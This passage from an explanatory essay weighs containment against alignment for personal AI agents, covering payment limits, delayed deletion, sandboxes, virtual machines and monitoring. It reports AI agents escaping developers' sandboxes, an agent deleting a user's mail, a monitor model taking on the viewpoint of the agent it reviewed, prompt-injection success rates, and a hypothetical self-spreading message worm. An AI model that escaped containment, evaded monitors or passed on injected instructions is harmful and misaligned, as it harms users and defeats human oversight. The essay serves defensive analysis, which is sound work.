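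The company that moves the money can enforce limits on payments. Fortune (2026) describes a scheme in which the shop checks a signed record of what the user authorised. If the record rules out buying, the purchase fails even when the agent has wider access to the account. Some of the technology already exists. Stripe, a payments company, offers tokens that don't reveal the card number and work only with one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a similar token that works only once.

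Suppose Ana approves a token for her electricity company that allows one payment of up to €90 and expires tomorrow. A thief with a different seller account can't use it, and an overcharge on her €84.20 bill can be at most €5.80. But if the agent can create ten such tokens, it can spend €900, so she also needs a limit on the total. In Stripe's system, the agent's side chooses each token's maximum and expiry date, so those limits protect Ana from a hijacked model only if ordinary code fills them in from what she approved.

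Money that an agent misspends may be difficult to recover. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that one US consumer law presumes a transfer was authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Credit card rules give buyers more recourse, since they can dispute charges for goods that were never accepted or did not arrive as agreed.

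Deletion is easier to reverse than disclosure. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions requested through its website by 48 hours but carried out requests from programs immediately. Afterwards, it applied the delay to both. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within two days and the agent can't make it permanent sooner. A disclosure can't be undone this way. Ana can change a leaked password, but she can't take back information about Mike's affair once a search company has it.

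### If the boundary fails

AI agents have escaped from sandboxes where their developers were testing them, so users also have to consider what an agent could reach if it escaped.

An agent that takes over the kernel has escaped a process sandbox, but in a virtual machine it still has to get past the hypervisor. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, doubts that a virtual machine is enough. He quotes a tester of GPT 5.6-Cyber, who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not contain a model skilled at hacking because the virtual machine offered too much to attack. Even a virtual display adds code that might contain a flaw.

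Anthropic, by contrast, reports that hypervisors and established kernel protections have been dependable in its products, while software it wrote itself was often the weak point, as with the check on approved addresses. In three other cases, Claude Code ran instructions from a downloaded project before the user had said whether to trust it. These findings are compatible because Anthropic described products in use and the tester examined what a model with strong hacking skills could break. Ana probably has more to fear from a badly written proxy than from a broken hypervisor, unless her agent runs such a model or an attacker can direct one at her machine.

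A process sandbox is reasonable for running familiar tools on files the user has backed up. A stripped-down virtual machine, without a display or shared clipboard, suits code from strangers. Separate processors and memory make sense when an escape could expose something the user can't replace, such as the keys to their savings. Even an agent that controls its own kernel and hypervisor can then communicate only through the message channels that the hardware provides.

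But physical separation doesn't limit access that Ana gives the agent on purpose. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini. Even if she had used that computer for nothing else, the agent could still have deleted her mail, because the mailbox was online.

Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to supervise. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but does not replace live monitoring.

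### Is sandboxing sufficient?

Green took up this question in Cryptography Engineering's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, after AI developers disclosed several escapes. Many security engineers blamed the developers' infrastructure, arguing that people know how to build sound sandboxes and the AI companies had not done so. Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped from most networks in this way, given the right software around it.

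Many alignment researchers argue that no sandbox will contain a sufficiently intelligent agent, and that a useful agent needs too much access to be fully confined. They conclude that developers must build models that do not try to exceed their authority.

Green agrees with much of the engineers' complaint. He thinks OpenAI effectively had no security team with clear authority over its training and evaluation runs. The incidents therefore can't show whether good containment would have worked.

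He also thinks that even with good containment, somebody would have to inspect what goes in and out of the sandbox. He compares a sandboxed agent to a prisoner behind perfect walls whose front gate stays open all day for visitors and parcels. The walls only ensure that everything passes through the gate. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so another model would have to inspect it, probably a cheaper and less capable one. People would have to trust that model, and it would still need at least some fraction of the intelligence of the one it monitors. One reason for caution is that when analysts at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of one incident, it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

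The engineers can reply that many checks at the gate need no judgement, because ordinary code can enforce a spending limit, withhold a token or delay a deletion. They can also point to measured limits on how far models can be trusted. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

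Alignment researchers can reply that code enforces only the limits somebody thought of. Nobody had told the gym assistant not to cancel strangers' bookings. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

The two positions conflict only in their strongest forms, when one side says alignment is not the problem or the other says it is the only solution. Otherwise they deal with different parts of the same risk. Containment limits how much damage an agent can do, while the model's behaviour largely determines how often it does damage within that limit. The balance also differs between a laboratory and a home, because developers need realistic test environments with many tools and connections, which their researchers constantly change, whereas Ana can decline to connect her bank.

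Green worries most about agents that stay in their sandboxes but obey the wrong person. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. If personal agents read and send messages automatically, an attacker could plant one message that instructs each agent to pass it on. Green expects such a worm to eventually hit even a carefully designed product such as Meta's personal agent, Muse.

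Lists of trusted people would offer little protection, because the message would arrive from a friend's agent and go out to Ana's other friends. Requiring her approval for every outgoing message would stop her agent from spreading the worm unnoticed, but she would have to read each one first.
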